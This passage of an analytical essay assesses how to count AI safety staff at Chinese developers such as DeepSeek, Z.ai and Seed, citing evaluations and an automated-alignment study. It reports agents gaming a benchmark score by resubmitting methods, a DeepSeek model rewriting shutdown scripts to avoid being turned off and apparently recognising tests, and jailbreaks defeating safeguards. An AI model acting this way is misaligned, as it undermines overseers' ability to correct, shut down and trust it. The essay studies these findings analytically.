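The delay shows that someone at Z.ai could postpone a release on safety grounds, but public accounts don't identify who. It could have been the company's Safety Center or its chief executive. Z.ai also had a commercial reason to draw attention to the model's abilities. On the same day, it published a list of more than 2,400 vulnerabilities that its models had found, and it presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders.

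Z.ai had also fixed the length of the delay in advance. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with its partners, while OpenAI and Anthropic still required organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. If safety staff had a veto, the release date would depend on the test results. Two weeks may have been enough, but we can't tell from this release what Z.ai would have done if the tests had gone badly.

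Evidence about the other developers is thinner. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that Kimi, Moonshot's family of models, was curbing cyber offence. DeepSeek's December risk policy requires the company to run tests before releasing a model's weights, but this gives the testers authority only if a bad result can stop the release. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that developers had published safety results at or before launch for just nine of 857 Chinese models. That figure leaves out unpublished tests, so it is only weak evidence that safety staff had little influence.

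The government can also limit what a company's safety staff do. Colville reports that Z.ai later removed its list of vulnerabilities from its website and said that future findings would appear in state databases. He sees this as a sign that the government controls such disclosures even when a lab wants to make them.

### Outside labour

A developer can pay other organisations to do work that its own safety staff would otherwise do. DeepSeek did this when it commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which is the kind of work included in the narrow count.

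None of the report's five authors counts toward DeepSeek's headcount. If each spent eight weeks on the report (an invented figure), their combined work would equal about 0.8 full-time equivalents over a year. An employee who did the same work would raise DeepSeek's narrow count by one.

Outside testers may also have less influence than employees. Judging by its name, the model version appears to date from 13 August 2026, 15 weeks before Concordia published its findings on 26 November. Unless DeepSeek saw early results, the assessment came too late to affect that release.

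Some outside safety work on a developer's models isn't part of the developer's own effort. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* describes an assessment of DeepSeek's 4.1 version by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company. Fangcun's chief executive said the aim was to draw attention to industry-wide problems. Unless DeepSeek paid for the assessment, it isn't evidence of how much DeepSeek spends on safety.

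Seed may come to rely more on outside labour, as it plans to work with research institutions and third-party evaluators, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Chinese companies already write safety papers with universities and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. If Seed sends most of its testing to such partners or to contractors, its middle count could stay small while testing grows. An estimate should therefore list known outside projects next to the headcount, without adding their staff to it.

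### AI labour

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves. In August, researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether agents could mitigate ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure. The problems included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

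For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A separate monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own data. The agent then used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

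The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one of them unimproved. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

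On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflates it.

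The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, which would pay for less than seven hours of a researcher's time. But the $4 covers only running Claude, not the chips that trained the small models or the people who built the system and chose the benchmarks.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. The score covers only the ten problems in the study.

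This makes headcounts harder to compare, because ten people with good agents and enough chips could do far more of this kind of research than ten people without them. Chen and colleagues published their code, so Chinese developers could try it with their own models as the researchers. The study used only Claude in that role. The agents also reduced all ten problems in two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-4-32B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, without any work by either company's safety staff.

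Converting the agents' hours into full-time equivalents and adding them to a headcount would still be a mistake, because people have to check what the agents produce. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and one person spending 15 minutes on each proposal would need about ten working weeks to read them all. The monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of the methods (2.4 per cent), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

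Automated research is harder to check when the problem has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to supervise. Agents could then produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that its model was safe. A company that automates its research would still need staff who can judge it, and a narrow count is meant to include those staff.

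### Comparing staff with results

Two tests of DeepSeek's models in 2026 show how hard it is to infer staffing from safety results. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a May report for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request. Under three fairly simple attacks, its safeguards failed 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. One of the attacks was already public and had been written for an earlier DeepSeek model.

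Fixing a publicly known weakness is ordinary work that the middle count includes, so DeepSeek may have had few people doing it or given it a low priority. But DeepSeek's failures alone don't show that the team was small. The UK government's AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The time an attack takes is more informative. UK AISI found that getting past safeguards against biological misuse took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. The FAR.AI attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of effort. Longer attack times would suggest that a developer had put more work into its safeguards, but they wouldn't show how many people had done that work.

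Concordia's November assessment found that DeepSeek's model had become substantially safer since the April version, but deliberate attacks still lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. If the version names are dates, only 16 weeks separate the two models. DeepSeek may have hired more safety staff in that time, or a few engineers may have improved the training data.

Results also depend on how people use a model. In Concordia AI's tests without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases to avoid being turned off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent, although the developer and its staff were the same in both tests. Concordia advised caution about both figures because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

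Developers' rankings also change with the test. Concordia compared DeepSeek's model with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. With guardrails, the DeepSeek model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models, but it was clearly worse than the others at avoiding persuasion on harmful topics. A University of Hong Kong test of video models, which the business site Inc. Russia covered, dealt with harmful content rather than severe risks. MiniMax's Hailuo-2.3 came first for safety and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Pro came sixth, although ByteDance is a far larger company.

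Concordia also runs a monitoring platform that covers 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety with respect to loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. It had launched a new version of the platform a few weeks earlier, so a change in method may explain part of the rise.

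### Why a correlation is out of reach

Testing whether companies with more safety staff have safer models would require a headcount and a safety score for each company. With only six companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81, on a scale from −1 to 1, to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A correlation of 0.6 would have a standard margin of error from about −0.4 to 0.95, so larger teams could be associated with either safer or less safe models.

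The staff numbers are also uncertain. In the invented example below, both sets of headcounts fit within the ranges.

| Invented company | Range for safety staff | Safety score | Headcount, version 1 | Headcount, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 30 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 0 to 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 to 30 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

Version 1 gives a perfect positive correlation and version 2 a perfect negative one. The real evidence is worse, because DeepSeek's range is far wider than the ranges used here and most other companies have no usable range.

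Better headcount estimates still wouldn't show that extra staff made the models safer. A rich company can afford more safety staff, more chips and more outside testing, and any of these could improve its results. A company may also hire safety staff because its model did badly in a test, so the fastest-growing teams may be at the companies with the worst results.

### Why count people anyway

Headcount is more useful for following one company over time than for ranking several. Suppose a search finds 40 per cent of a company's safety staff each year. If it finds 8 people one year and 16 the next, the true number has risen from 20 to 40. Both counts are far too low, but they correctly show that the number doubled. This works only if the definition of safety staff and the sources stay the same and the search keeps finding the same proportion of staff.

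A headcount is also harder to inflate than a promise. A company can promise generous computing resources without spending anything, but to employ ten safety researchers for a year, it has to pay ten salaries and give up the other work those people could have done.

A headcount is most informative when it is zero. If safety is nobody's main job, a warning from an outside tester may go unread, and nobody has time set aside to check the work of AI agents or argue for delaying a release. Going from no safety staff to three therefore probably changes more than going from 100 to 103. But a zero is only informative if it comes from the company or a thorough search, and the zero at the bottom of DeepSeek's range comes from neither.
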